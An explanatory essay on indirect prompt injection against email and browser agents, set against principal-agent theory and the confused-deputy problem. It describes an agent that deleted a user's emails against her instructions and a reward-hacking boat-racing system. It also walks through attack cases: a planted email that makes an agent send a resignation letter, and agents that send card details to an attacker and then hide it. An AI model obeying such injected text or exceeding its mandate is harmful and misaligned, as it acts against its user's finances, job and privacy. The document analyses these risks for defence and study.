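# Third-party data access for AI agents and the loss of user control over delegated goals

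## What a user hands over with an open-ended task

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, such as those for reading or sending email. People now connect agents to their mail, files and calendars and give them loosely worded jobs, such as "sort out my inbox" or "deal with whatever came in overnight". To do this work, the agent has to read third-party content, meaning text not written by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for (here usually the user). This content includes incoming emails, web pages and shared documents, and some of it may contain instructions that a stranger put there for the agent to follow, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. An agent that follows these instructions still has all the account access the user granted, but uses it on someone else's behalf.

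How much harm this can do depends on what the user handed over at the start. That is usually more than the task required.

### How an agent works through a task

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, makes do with a working description: a system that pursues a goal for a user with the help of external tools. The language model at its centre takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a mailbox. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, does that part. The two work in a loop:

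1. The user types a request, and the harness passes it to the model along with a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, for instance a search for unread messages.
3. The harness runs the call against the mail service and receives a list of messages.
4. The harness adds that list to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output.
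5. The model produces another call (open this thread, label that one), and the cycle repeats until it produces a closing reply to the user.

Most of what follows depends on step 4. The user's request and the body of every email the agent opens end up in the same running text, and the model works out its next action from all of it. This is deliberate. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved to Thursday, a useful agent should change what it does with the calendar.

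### Connecting an account

Users normally give an agent access to their accounts through a standard called OAuth 2.0, rather than by sharing a password. Anthropic's *Claude for Gmail* (2025) describes the process. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, sends the user to Google, which shows a consent screen listing the kinds of access the software is requesting. If the user accepts, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that the harness attaches to its requests as proof of consent. Panaversity's *Granting Email Access*, a beginners' lesson from an online course, also explains that the agent gets a credential with limited access, which separate tools for reading, drafting and sending all use.

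Each token comes with scopes, which are named portions of access. A mail service can offer one scope for reading, one for sending and one that includes deletion, and a developer requests the ones the product's features need. The consent screen therefore covers what the product might do for any user, whatever task this user has in mind. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, users should expect Google's screen to mention sending. The mention appears even for someone who only wants to clear away old newsletters.

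The agent's access also continues after the task is finished. According to Anthropic's setup guide, a user connects Gmail once, and Claude can then search the mail in any conversation where the connector is on. Access tokens often expire within hours, but the mail service usually issues a second, longer-lived token that the software can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The access lasts until the user disconnects it in the settings of either Claude or the Google account.

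Users give agents standing access partly for convenience. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open research problem how to grant an agent each permission only when a task requires it and revoke it straight afterwards. The Forum says this is difficult because much of the value of agents lies in recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. Some connection standards already let users allow a tool for a single task, or allow access to sensitive information once, though the Forum adds that the protection depends on how carefully developers implement them. Asking for consent before every run is impractical for a job that runs every morning. Since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), scheduled tasks in Claude's Cowork feature can run while all of the user's devices are offline.

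### What a mail agent may do

Until last summer, Claude could search and read Gmail messages and write drafts, but it could not send email. Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported the change on 19 August. Anthropic's help page now lists searching and reading mail, opening attachments, drafting, sending, replying, forwarding and organising with labels. Claude can also archive messages or move them to the trash, but it cannot delete them permanently, as Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* notes. In July 2026, Anthropic added tools for Microsoft Outlook that can draft, send and organise mail and change mailbox settings once an organisation's administrators approve them.

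At launch, Claude asked by default before sending an email, and users could turn this off, according to Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. Anthropic's current wording limits that default to use "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval, and a message can go out unseen unless the check flags it or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns on the same page that the check can miss risky actions. On 22 October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. New subscribers may well start in a mode they never chose, in which Claude can send mail without asking. Anyone who prefers to approve each message can switch to manual mode or,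 where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

A mail connector has a list of tools that a user could read, but a browser agent has no comparable list. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser much as the user would. It can therefore do roughly whatever the user could do on any site where the browser is logged in.

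### How many people have granted such access

At the beginning of 2026, people outside software development began to let agents manage calendars, read and write files and control browsers, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The reporter, who has covered cybersecurity for years and was wary of the idea, now has agents that triage her email and fill out her expense reports.

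The most specific figures come from a 2026 consumer survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes. Consumers had given agents access to:

| Account or application | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browsers | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendars | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
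| Financial accounts | 20% |

Users hand over access to their email first and their money last, which suggests that they consider the inbox less sensitive. It seems doubtful that it is, because bank statements and login codes tend to arrive by email.

The 36% is also hard to interpret because TechRadar gives no sample size and does not explain whether "consumers" means all adults, people who use AI, or only people who already use agents. The previous year's edition, *2025* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), used a Morning Consult survey of 5,031 US adults, weighted to represent the country, but that does not show who answered the question about agents a year later. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a different survey, of 7,675 people, which found that only 8% of US adults use agentic AI and 18% call agents a good idea. Unless the two surveys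 defined "agent" very differently, 36% cannot be a share of all adults. If it is a share of agent users, and the 8% is right, about 3% of American adults have given an agent access to their email.

Menlo Ventures also has an interest in the subject. The web page for its report on business spending, *2026* (2026), carries a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing "from your partners". National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* mentions other surveys in which people seemed reluctant to let agents read their email. The safest reading is that people who use agents commonly give them access to email, but that these people are still a minority.

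### "Tidy my inbox"

Suppose one of these people has connected a Gmail account and types "tidy my inbox". The request leaves nearly everything open:

- What is junk? A newsletter that the user has not opened since spring may be clutter, or may be the one she keeps for her work.
- Which messages need an answer, and what may the answer promise?
- Whom should the agent unsubscribe from?
- Should old mail go to the archive or the trash, and how old is old?

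The agent cannot settle any of this from a three-word request, so it has to look at the mail. Subject lines are often not enough, because "Invoice attached" from an unknown sender could be spam or an overdue bill, and someone has to open the message to find out. To unsubscribe, the agent has to do more than read. It usually has to use a link or an address that the sender supplied, which means acting on something a stranger wrote.

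Answering mail is the most awkward case. Ordinary correspondence is full of requests, such as to confirm by Friday or to send the slides again. A user who wants her mail answered wants the agent to consider these requests and carry out some of them. An agent that ignored everything strangers wrote would be safe from them but couldn't do the job. She is therefore asking it to let other people's text influence what it does, up to a limit that she has not stated and may not have thought about.

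### Goal, mandate and permission

The phrase "access to my email" conflates the delegated goal, the mandate and permission. The delegated goal is the outcome the user asked for, here an organised inbox. The mandate is what she has authorised the agent to do for this task. Permission is what the agent can technically do with her accounts. Google holds a record of the scopes she accepted, and the provider publishes the tools. Nobody has written down the mandate, which consists mostly of things a considerate human assistant would take for granted.

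Anthropic's *Gmail*, the connector's entry in the company's directory, lists 24 tools. Sorted by what they do and set against the request, they look like this:

| What the agent can do | Did "tidy my inbox" need it? |
|---|---|
| Label messages, mark them as spam, move them to the trash | Yes |
| Search the mailbox and open whole threads | For the inbox, yes; for years of archived mail, no |
| Create filters | Perhaps, though a filter goes on sorting mail after the task is over |
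| Draft replies | Only if tidying includes answering |
| Send replies | Only if the user wanted answers to go out in her name |
| Send new messages | No |
| Forward messages | No |

Another user would fill in the right-hand column differently. Someone who sends every invoice to an accountant might count forwarding as part of tidying the inbox. The left-hand column would stay the same, because the connector gives every user the same tools.

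An agent can exceed its mandate even without an attacker. Engadget recalls how the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, against her explicit instructions. Those instructions had not removed its ability to delete. In the Frontier Model Forum's view, the damage from a failure grows directly with the trust and permissions the user has granted, whatever the cause.

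In December 2025, OpenAI advised users of its browser agent to avoid broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden or malicious content to influence the agent, even with safeguards in place. It said that specific, well-scoped tasks are safer but do not remove the risk. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), published a month earlier, illustrates the same advice with a user who asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight. One of those emails misleads the agent into looking for bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The agent could reach the statements because the user had given it access to her mailbox to answer her mail.

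The advice is sound because a specific prompt gives a model or a monitoring program something definite to check an action against. Forwarding a bank statement is plainly outside the task if the user asks the agent to archive every newsletter older than a month, whereas almost anything can pass for part of "whatever action is needed". But a careful prompt narrows only what the agent is asked to do. The token still allows everything it allowed before, including the forwarding. The user also has to do more herself, since deciding which senders are junk and which letters deserve a reply is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

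OpenAI's second recommendation, to run the agent logged out of the user's accounts whenever the task allows it, does reduce the agent's permissions. This works for researching a holiday but not for handling an inbox, which the agent cannot open without logging in.

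## How a stranger's text replaces the user's goal

When an agent opens an email, the text enters the same model context as the user's request, so an instruction in the email can change what the agent does next without any software malfunction.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next token. By the time an agent has opened a few emails, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the emails. Developers mark each part with its role, such as "user" or "tool". During training, the model learns to treat text marked "user" as a request and text marked "tool" as information.

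But the markers are also tokens, and they affect the prediction the same way other tokens do. No separate component reads them and stops the model from acting on a sentence that appears in the wrong place.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which a passage submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation and write something else. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a customer's text into a single string. Web developers had made the same mistake with databases, which allowed an attack called SQL injection, where a visitor typed a database command into a form field meant for a name and the database ran it. They fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that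 the database never interprets the text as a command.

Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but in April 2023 he said it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, came to much the same view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he wrote that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, so developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

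In the early examples, attackers typed the text into the system themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described an indirect form, in which the victim's own assistant fetches the text. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and listed assistants that read and send email among the likely targets. They also noted that an attacker might not need to script every step, because a model given only a goal could work out many of them. Better planning by the agent can therefore help an attacker as well as the user.

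### How weak the role markers are

A model can mistake information for instructions even when nobody is attacking it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-medium, as an email client. Its instructions allowed it to send email at the user's request but prohibited it from following any instructions it found in an email. The user asked for a summary. One of the emails, from Daniel, was about a team event and asked the recipient to confirm receipt, so the model sent him a confirmation.

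Daniel had written to a person, and his request was reasonable. An attacker writes an email to cause the same mistake on purpose.

Zverev and colleagues also gave a formal measure of how well a model keeps the two kinds of text apart. Let *s* be the instructions, *d* the data and *x* a short request. The model *g* runs twice, once with *x* placed among the data and once with *x* placed among the instructions, and a function *D* measures how much the two sets of likely outputs differ. The separation score is the average over many examples:

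sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

A score near zero means that the model behaves the same way wherever the request appears. To test this in practice, the researchers chose requests whose answers contain a telltale word. In one example, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends by asking for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the passage. Across 9,160 examples, no tested model achieved high separation. Careful prompting and extra training either did little or made the models less useful.

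The architecture partly explains this. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that an ordinary model uses the same embedding whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. The model has to infer the difference from the surrounding text, including its wording and style as well as the markers.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a text's style or its role marker has more influence on how a model classifies it internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then showed the models text written by real users but marked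 as tool output. In four openly available models, the classifier still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output, which showed that style had more influence than the marker.

In 1,000 further trials that tested hijacking, an agent summarised a web page containing a command to send out a private file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The agent obeyed in 2% of trials where the command registered least as user text, and in 70% where it registered most. The classifier took its reading before the model produced any of its response, so the reading is hard to explain as a by-product of obeying.

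These were mid-sized models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest ones. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except the smallest, where 26% succeeded. The markers and the training behind them make injections less likely to succeed, but don't reliably block them.

### The resignation letter

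The clearest demonstration comes from OpenAI, in its December 2025 post on the ChatGPT Atlas browser agent. The company had trained a language model to search for injections that would work on the agent, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. One of the attacks it found went as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write to the user's chief executive and resign.
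2. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply.
3. While working on this, the agent comes across the email and reads it.
4. The agent treats the instructions in it as authoritative and sends the chief executive a letter of resignation in the user's name.
5. The agent never writes the out-of-office reply.

OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the company says the updated agent notices this attempt and asks the user what to do. The demonstration is a single case that OpenAI chose, so it shows that such a takeover was possible but not how often one would succeed.

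### Where the goal changes

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, give a notation for what happens between steps 3 and 4. At step *t*, the agent has a context *H*, made up of the user's task *T* and all the actions *A* and observations *O* so far. An observation is whatever a tool returned, such as the body of an email. The model, written π, assigns a probability to each possible next action given that context, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities:

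*Hₜ* = (*T*, *A₁* … *Aₜ₋₁*, *O₁* … *Oₜ₋₁*)

*Aₜ* ~ π( · | *Hₜ*)

Now suppose that the tool returns *O′ₜ*, an observation containing the attacker's text. The next context becomes *H′ₜ₊₁*, and the agent draws its next action from that:

*A′ₜ₊₁* ~ π( · | *H′ₜ₊₁*)

The attacker has not altered the model π, and *T* is still there, word for word. Only one observation differs between the two cases, and it has shifted the probabilities towards an action that serves the attacker. The goal changes when the agent draws *A′ₜ₊₁*. In the demonstration, this happens when the agent has read the planted email and turns to the letter instead of the out-of-office reply.

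"Replacing the goal" is therefore partly a figure of speech. In an agent of this basic design, the user's request is one item in the context, and it guides the agent only as far as it influences the next prediction. The software does not keep the goal in a protected place that an attacker would have to overwrite, so a planted email can influence the agent more than the request does, even though the request is unchanged.

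The email also stays in the context. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary agent processes the injected text again at every later step, so the attacker gets several chances. In its tests of undefended agents on runs of four tool calls, injections in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for the second, 6% for the third and none for the fourth. Part of that decline may come from how run length was counted. If it is the number of calls the agent actually made, an agent that read the injection in its last result made no later call that could carry it out. An advantage from arriving early is plausible, but these figures probably overstate it.

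### Why no permission check fails

After the agent decides to send the letter, the mail service checks that the connector's access token or the browser's login is valid. For a token, it also checks that the scopes include sending. These checks succeed, as they should, because the user granted that access.

When an agent sends an email, its request to the service includes the recipient, subject and body, but not the purpose of the email or the sentence in the context that prompted the agent to send it. An out-of-office reply and a resignation letter use the same fields. The attacker does not need to steal a password or break into the account, because the agent already has access. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority tricks it into using it. David C suggests judging the possible damage by the worst an attacker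 could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### The user's task is replaced

Whether the user notices a hijacking depends largely on what happens to her own task. The resignation letter is an example of replacement, in which the agent drops her task and does the attacker's. The out-of-office reply she asked for is missing, which gives her reason to look into what the agent did, but by then the chief executive has the letter.

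### A second task is added

An agent can also carry out the attacker's task and then return to the user's. The user gets the summary or draft she asked for, and the agent's closing message looks normal. Her account may contain a record of the attacker's task, such as an extra sent message, but she has no particular reason to check.

In *Control at Stake*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied attacks of this kind on email agents. In one case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4 to fetch her latest emails, one of which came from the attacker. The agent searched the mailbox for payment records, sent the details, including card numbers, to the attacker's address, and then gave the user the emails she had asked for. Both accounts belonged to the researchers, who did not use real users' mail in any part of the study.

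To find out how common the weakness was, researchers collected 63 working agent applications from public repositories and identified 22 that could handle email. The study covered 20 mail services, and pairing each application with the ones it supported produced 117 configurations. The researchers ran each configuration with 12 models, making 1,404 agents. An attack counted as successful only if the agent found payment information, extracted the private details, drafted a message containing them and sent it to the attacker.

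All 1,404 agents eventually gave in to the attack. This overstates how vulnerable they were, because the researchers kept attacking each agent until it gave in, so even one that failed only occasionally would fail in the end. The agents are also variations on 22 applications. The number of attempts is more informative than the final success rate. The researchers made 2,852 attempts, an average of 2.03 per agent, so about one in two emails succeeded.

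A separate test fixed the number of attempts in advance. The researchers built 48 agents from four common programming frameworks and the same 12 models, and attacked each one 40 times. Of the 1,920 attempts, 1,271 succeeded, or 66.2%. The rate varied from 45% with Gemini 2.0 to 83% with DeepSeek-V3. It also depended on what the attacker wanted:

| What the attacker wanted the agent to do | Successful attempts out of 480 | Share |
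|---|---|---|
| Give the user a false account of an email | 375 | 78% |
| Search the mailbox | 335 | 70% |
| Create a draft | 298 | 62% |
| Send an email | 263 | 55% |

Sending was the hardest, partly because some models prompted the user for confirmation first. These figures describe systems from early 2025, so 66% is not an estimate of the risk of using an email agent today. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which their makers have since replaced, and Wu and colleagues found that application developers had generally not added their own checks on the models' tool calls.

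*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls a successful attack covert when the agent's final response shows no sign of it. In tests on four models, covertness depended on whether the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. The study used a language model to judge which responses revealed the attack, and human reviewers checked some of its decisions. It covered only single requests, so a user might still notice something later in a longer conversation.

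*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants tried to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any clue in its final response. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below the 66% in *Control at Stake*, and some of the difference probably reflects real progress, but the two studies used different attacks, tasks and definitions of success, so the gap does not measure the improvement. Even a 0.5% rate means one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily send 200 emails.

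### The user's own task is bent

In the third outcome, the agent does the job the user asked for, but in a way that serves someone else. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an attacker could make an assistant give a wrong summary of someone else's email. In the first row of the table above, for example, the user asked for her most recent message, and the agent falsely told her that an official sender wanted her to pay an electricity bill on the attacker's website.

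This outcome can be the hardest to notice because nothing is missing and the agent may not have done anything extra. The evidence is the false result itself, which the user can recognise only by comparing it with the original emails she used the agent to avoid reading. Similarly, if she asks for a good hotel and the agent recommends one because it followed an instruction in a planted review, the recommendation looks like any other.

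Attacks that only change what an agent puts into a tool it is already using are harder to prevent by taking tools away. He and colleagues distinguish these from attacks that need a tool the user's task does not require. An agent summarising emails has no need to transfer money, so a developer can block transfers. But an agent asked to publish a summary must be able to publish, and an attacker can still influence what the summary says.

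In the extreme cases of this category, it is unclear whether anyone has hijacked the agent. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that other people can edit. An attacker only has to add an item. The agent then does what the user asked, and no analysis of the text will expose a change of goal, because the user let the file determine the goal. Their defence is not meant to stop such cases, or attacks that affect only the text an agent writes and involve no tool. These exclusions are reasonable for a defence that examines tool calls, but they leave out much of what can go wrong with a request like "tidy my inbox".

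### Measuring a hijack

Much of the research on defences relies on AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced. It simulates four settings with working tools and invented data. Each has a set of user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and a set of injected goals, such as sending a security code to the attacker. The environment combines every user task with every injected goal from the same setting:

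| Setting | User tasks | Injected goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one of the travel pairs, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and the attacker wants a booking at the most expensive hotel in Paris. Both goals require the same booking tool.

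For each pair, the environment plants the attacker's text where a stranger could have put it, such as the body of an email, and runs the agent. Ordinary code then compares the accounts before and after to see whether a message went out or money moved. The designers chose code over a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. The results give three numbers:

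- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

A low attack success rate means little without the other two measures, since an agent that does nothing would score zero. A low rate can also reflect incompetence. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had redirected them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also runs each injected goal as an ordinary user request, to check whether the agent can do it at all.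 The study counts more than 900 pairs in the current collection.

The three numbers do not distinguish all the outcomes a user would care about. An attack counts as successful whether the agent then does the user's task or abandons it, although only an abandoned task gives the user a reason to investigate. *Will the User Ever Know?* proposes a covert success rate to capture this difference. A check of only the state of the accounts does not detect a slanted summary, because the summary changes nothing in the mailbox.

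Many of AgentDojo's tasks are also much more specific than what people ask of a mail agent. If the user only wants to know how many appointments she has, the agent can ignore every instruction it finds in her calendar and still answer correctly. An agent answering her mail cannot ignore every instruction in it. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a monitoring program for agents, adds a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, for this reason. Its tasks are longer and less predictable, and some of the third-party content contains instructions that help with the user's task, so an agent that ignores all instructions in that content will fail.

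## The gap between principal and agent

Economists and lawyers studied delegation long before software could act as an agent, and much of what they learned about human agents also applies to an AI agent that handles email. Their best-known remedy is to arrange pay and penalties so that serving the principal is in the agent's own interest. This assumes that the agent has interests of its own, but an AI agent misled by a stranger's email may have none that conflict with the user's.

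### The problem as economists state it

In 1973, the economist Ross called agency one of the oldest forms of social interaction and found elements of it in almost every contract. Jensen and Meckling's definition in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) fits the inbox well: a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling were writing about company managers, who can spend shareholders' money on things the shareholders do not want.

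They divided the cost of this into three parts:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent, including through budget limits and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to ensure that the principal is compensated for bad behaviour. Residual loss is the monetary value of the harm that remains because the agent still makes some decisions the principal would not have wanted.

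For a user with a mail agent, monitoring is the time she spends checking the sent folder. The residual loss might be an unpaid bill that the agent mistook for spam. Bonding has no exact counterpart because the software has no money to pledge, though its provider could promise compensation. Jensen and Meckling did not expect anyone to eliminate the residual loss, since monitoring also takes resources. A user who read every message would catch most of the agent's mistakes, but she would also be doing the work she had delegated.

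Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) explains why monitoring is hard. In what he called hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does and cannot infer it from the result, which also depends on chance. A patient who recovers slowly does not know whether the doctor was careless. In hidden information, the agent knows something the principal does not, so the principal may see exactly what the agent did and still not know whether it was right.

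Both problems arise when an agent tidies a user's inbox. If she looks only at the tidied inbox, she will not notice that the agent forwarded a message. Even with a full list of the agent's actions, she cannot judge whether it was right to archive a letter she has not read.

Economists usually write the hidden-action problem as follows. The agent chooses an action *a*, which costs it effort *c*(*a*). The outcome *x* depends partly on the action and partly on chance, and the principal pays *s*(*x*), an amount that depends only on the outcome. If *u* is the value the agent places on the payment, it chooses the action that maximises

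E[ *u*( *s*(*x*) ) | *a* ] − *c*(*a*)

The principal cannot choose the agent's action *a*, but she can choose the payment rule *s* so that the agent's best choice is also good for her. Arrow's example is a landlord who cannot see how hard a tenant farmer works, so he pays him a share of the crop. A fixed rent would give the tenant an even stronger reason to work but would leave him with all the risk of bad weather.

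Arrow also pointed out that real arrangements often depart from this model. Doctors' fees usually do not depend on whether the patient gets better, and professional ethics and reputation provide much of the incentive that comes from payment in the model.

### What the contract leaves out

The payment rule is only as good as the principal's description of what she wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) begins with an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, because people do not foresee everything, drafting terms for what they do foresee takes time, and courts cannot verify some conditions. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

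Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers face the same difficulty when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. They say such errors are routine and largely unavoidable.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she would lose money, damage her reputation or at least be embarrassed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

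"Tidy my inbox" is an incomplete contract because most of what the user is asking for is unwritten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building systems that can find the missing terms by consulting the norms around them. They advise against writing particular norms into the system, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. For example, a robot moving boxes should normally avoid knocking over a vase, but the vase matters much less if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

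Prompt injection exploits the same gap. If the user has not said how to handle an email that asks for her bank statements, the agent has to infer what she wants, and the attacker can suggest an answer in the email. An agent that is better at inferring unstated wishes from context could therefore be more useful but also easier to mislead, unless it can tell whose suggestions to follow.

Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks can widen the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from contract theory that teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect the parts of teaching that tests do not measure. A developer can easily check whether an agent completed its task, but checking whether it stayed within an unwritten mandate is much harder.

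### Why incentives miss a hijacked agent

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that human agents have their own aims, while an AI agent in principle has the goal its designer gave it. But they add that if the reward differs from what people want, the system will pursue the reward at people's expense, and it makes sense to analyse it as a party with a competing interest. Such a mismatch could explain some cases of overstepping, but an agent can be hijacked without one.

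Two human assistants might each send a client's bank statements to a fraudster for different reasons. One takes a bribe, and better pay or the fear of prison might have stopped him. The other follows instructions in a letter that seems to come from the client. She would have refused a bribe, but a bonus for loyal service would not have stopped her, because she thought she was serving the client loyally.

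The agent that resigned on its user's behalf in OpenAI's demonstration resembles the deceived assistant, because it treated the planted email as authoritative. Similarly, in experiments by Ye and colleagues, agents obeyed a command far more often when it registered internally as the user's own text. The confusion can also occur without an attack. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed around one person and describes, among other problems, an assistant treating someone else's speech as its user's.

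An economist could object that penalties also make people more careful. The deceived assistant might have phoned the client if she could lose her job over a mistake, and Arrow treats a driver's care on the road as a hidden action. Training a model to resist injections works similarly, by penalising the wrong response until it becomes rarer. But this training mainly improves the model's ability to recognise who is speaking, and does not give a reluctant agent a reason to be loyal.

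The provider has money at stake and decides how much to spend on training and safeguards, but users cannot see how careful it has been. The classical model describes the relationship between user and provider quite well, and incentives such as lost customers or legal liability can influence the provider, though not the software. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the conventional tools will work on the agents themselves. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail when nobody can interpret an agent's decisions and it acts faster than people can follow.

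### Hardy's confused deputy

Computer security has a better model for the agent's mistake. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file to receive debugging information.
2. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the compiler. They gave it a licence to write to files in its own directory, where they kept the statistics.
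3. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer found out the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging information.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence to write there and allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy asks who is to blame and finds no good answer. The compiler could have refused to write to any other directory, but customers had legitimate reasons to send their output elsewhere. It could have checked for the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone else gave the compiler a new licence.

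The parts correspond closely to those of a hijacked mail agent:

| Tymshare | The inbox |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| Its licence to write in the system directory | The access token and its scopes |
| The customer who names the billing file | The stranger who writes the email |
| The operating system, which checks the licence | The mail service, which checks the token |
| The billing records | The user's bank statements, or her job |

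Hardy's point about the new licence applies too. Before Claude could send email, an injected instruction to write to someone could produce only a draft in Gmail. The same instruction became more dangerous when Anthropic added the sending tool.

The comparison is imperfect because a stranger whose email an agent reads has much more control than the Tymshare customer had. The customer could choose where the compiler wrote, but the compiler's code fixed what it would do there. An email can influence both which tool the agent uses and how the agent uses it.

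Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which it was using. The engineers first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would hand over a capability for his own output file, but he could not direct the compiler to the billing records because he had no capability for them.

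To choose the right authority for an action, a mail agent must know whose text led to that action. A language model working from a single running text keeps no reliable record of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, classifies prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. It separates two records that a check would need, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. An inbox appears in both, because the user has authorised the agent to read it and strangers write its contents.

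### Overstepping when nobody attacks

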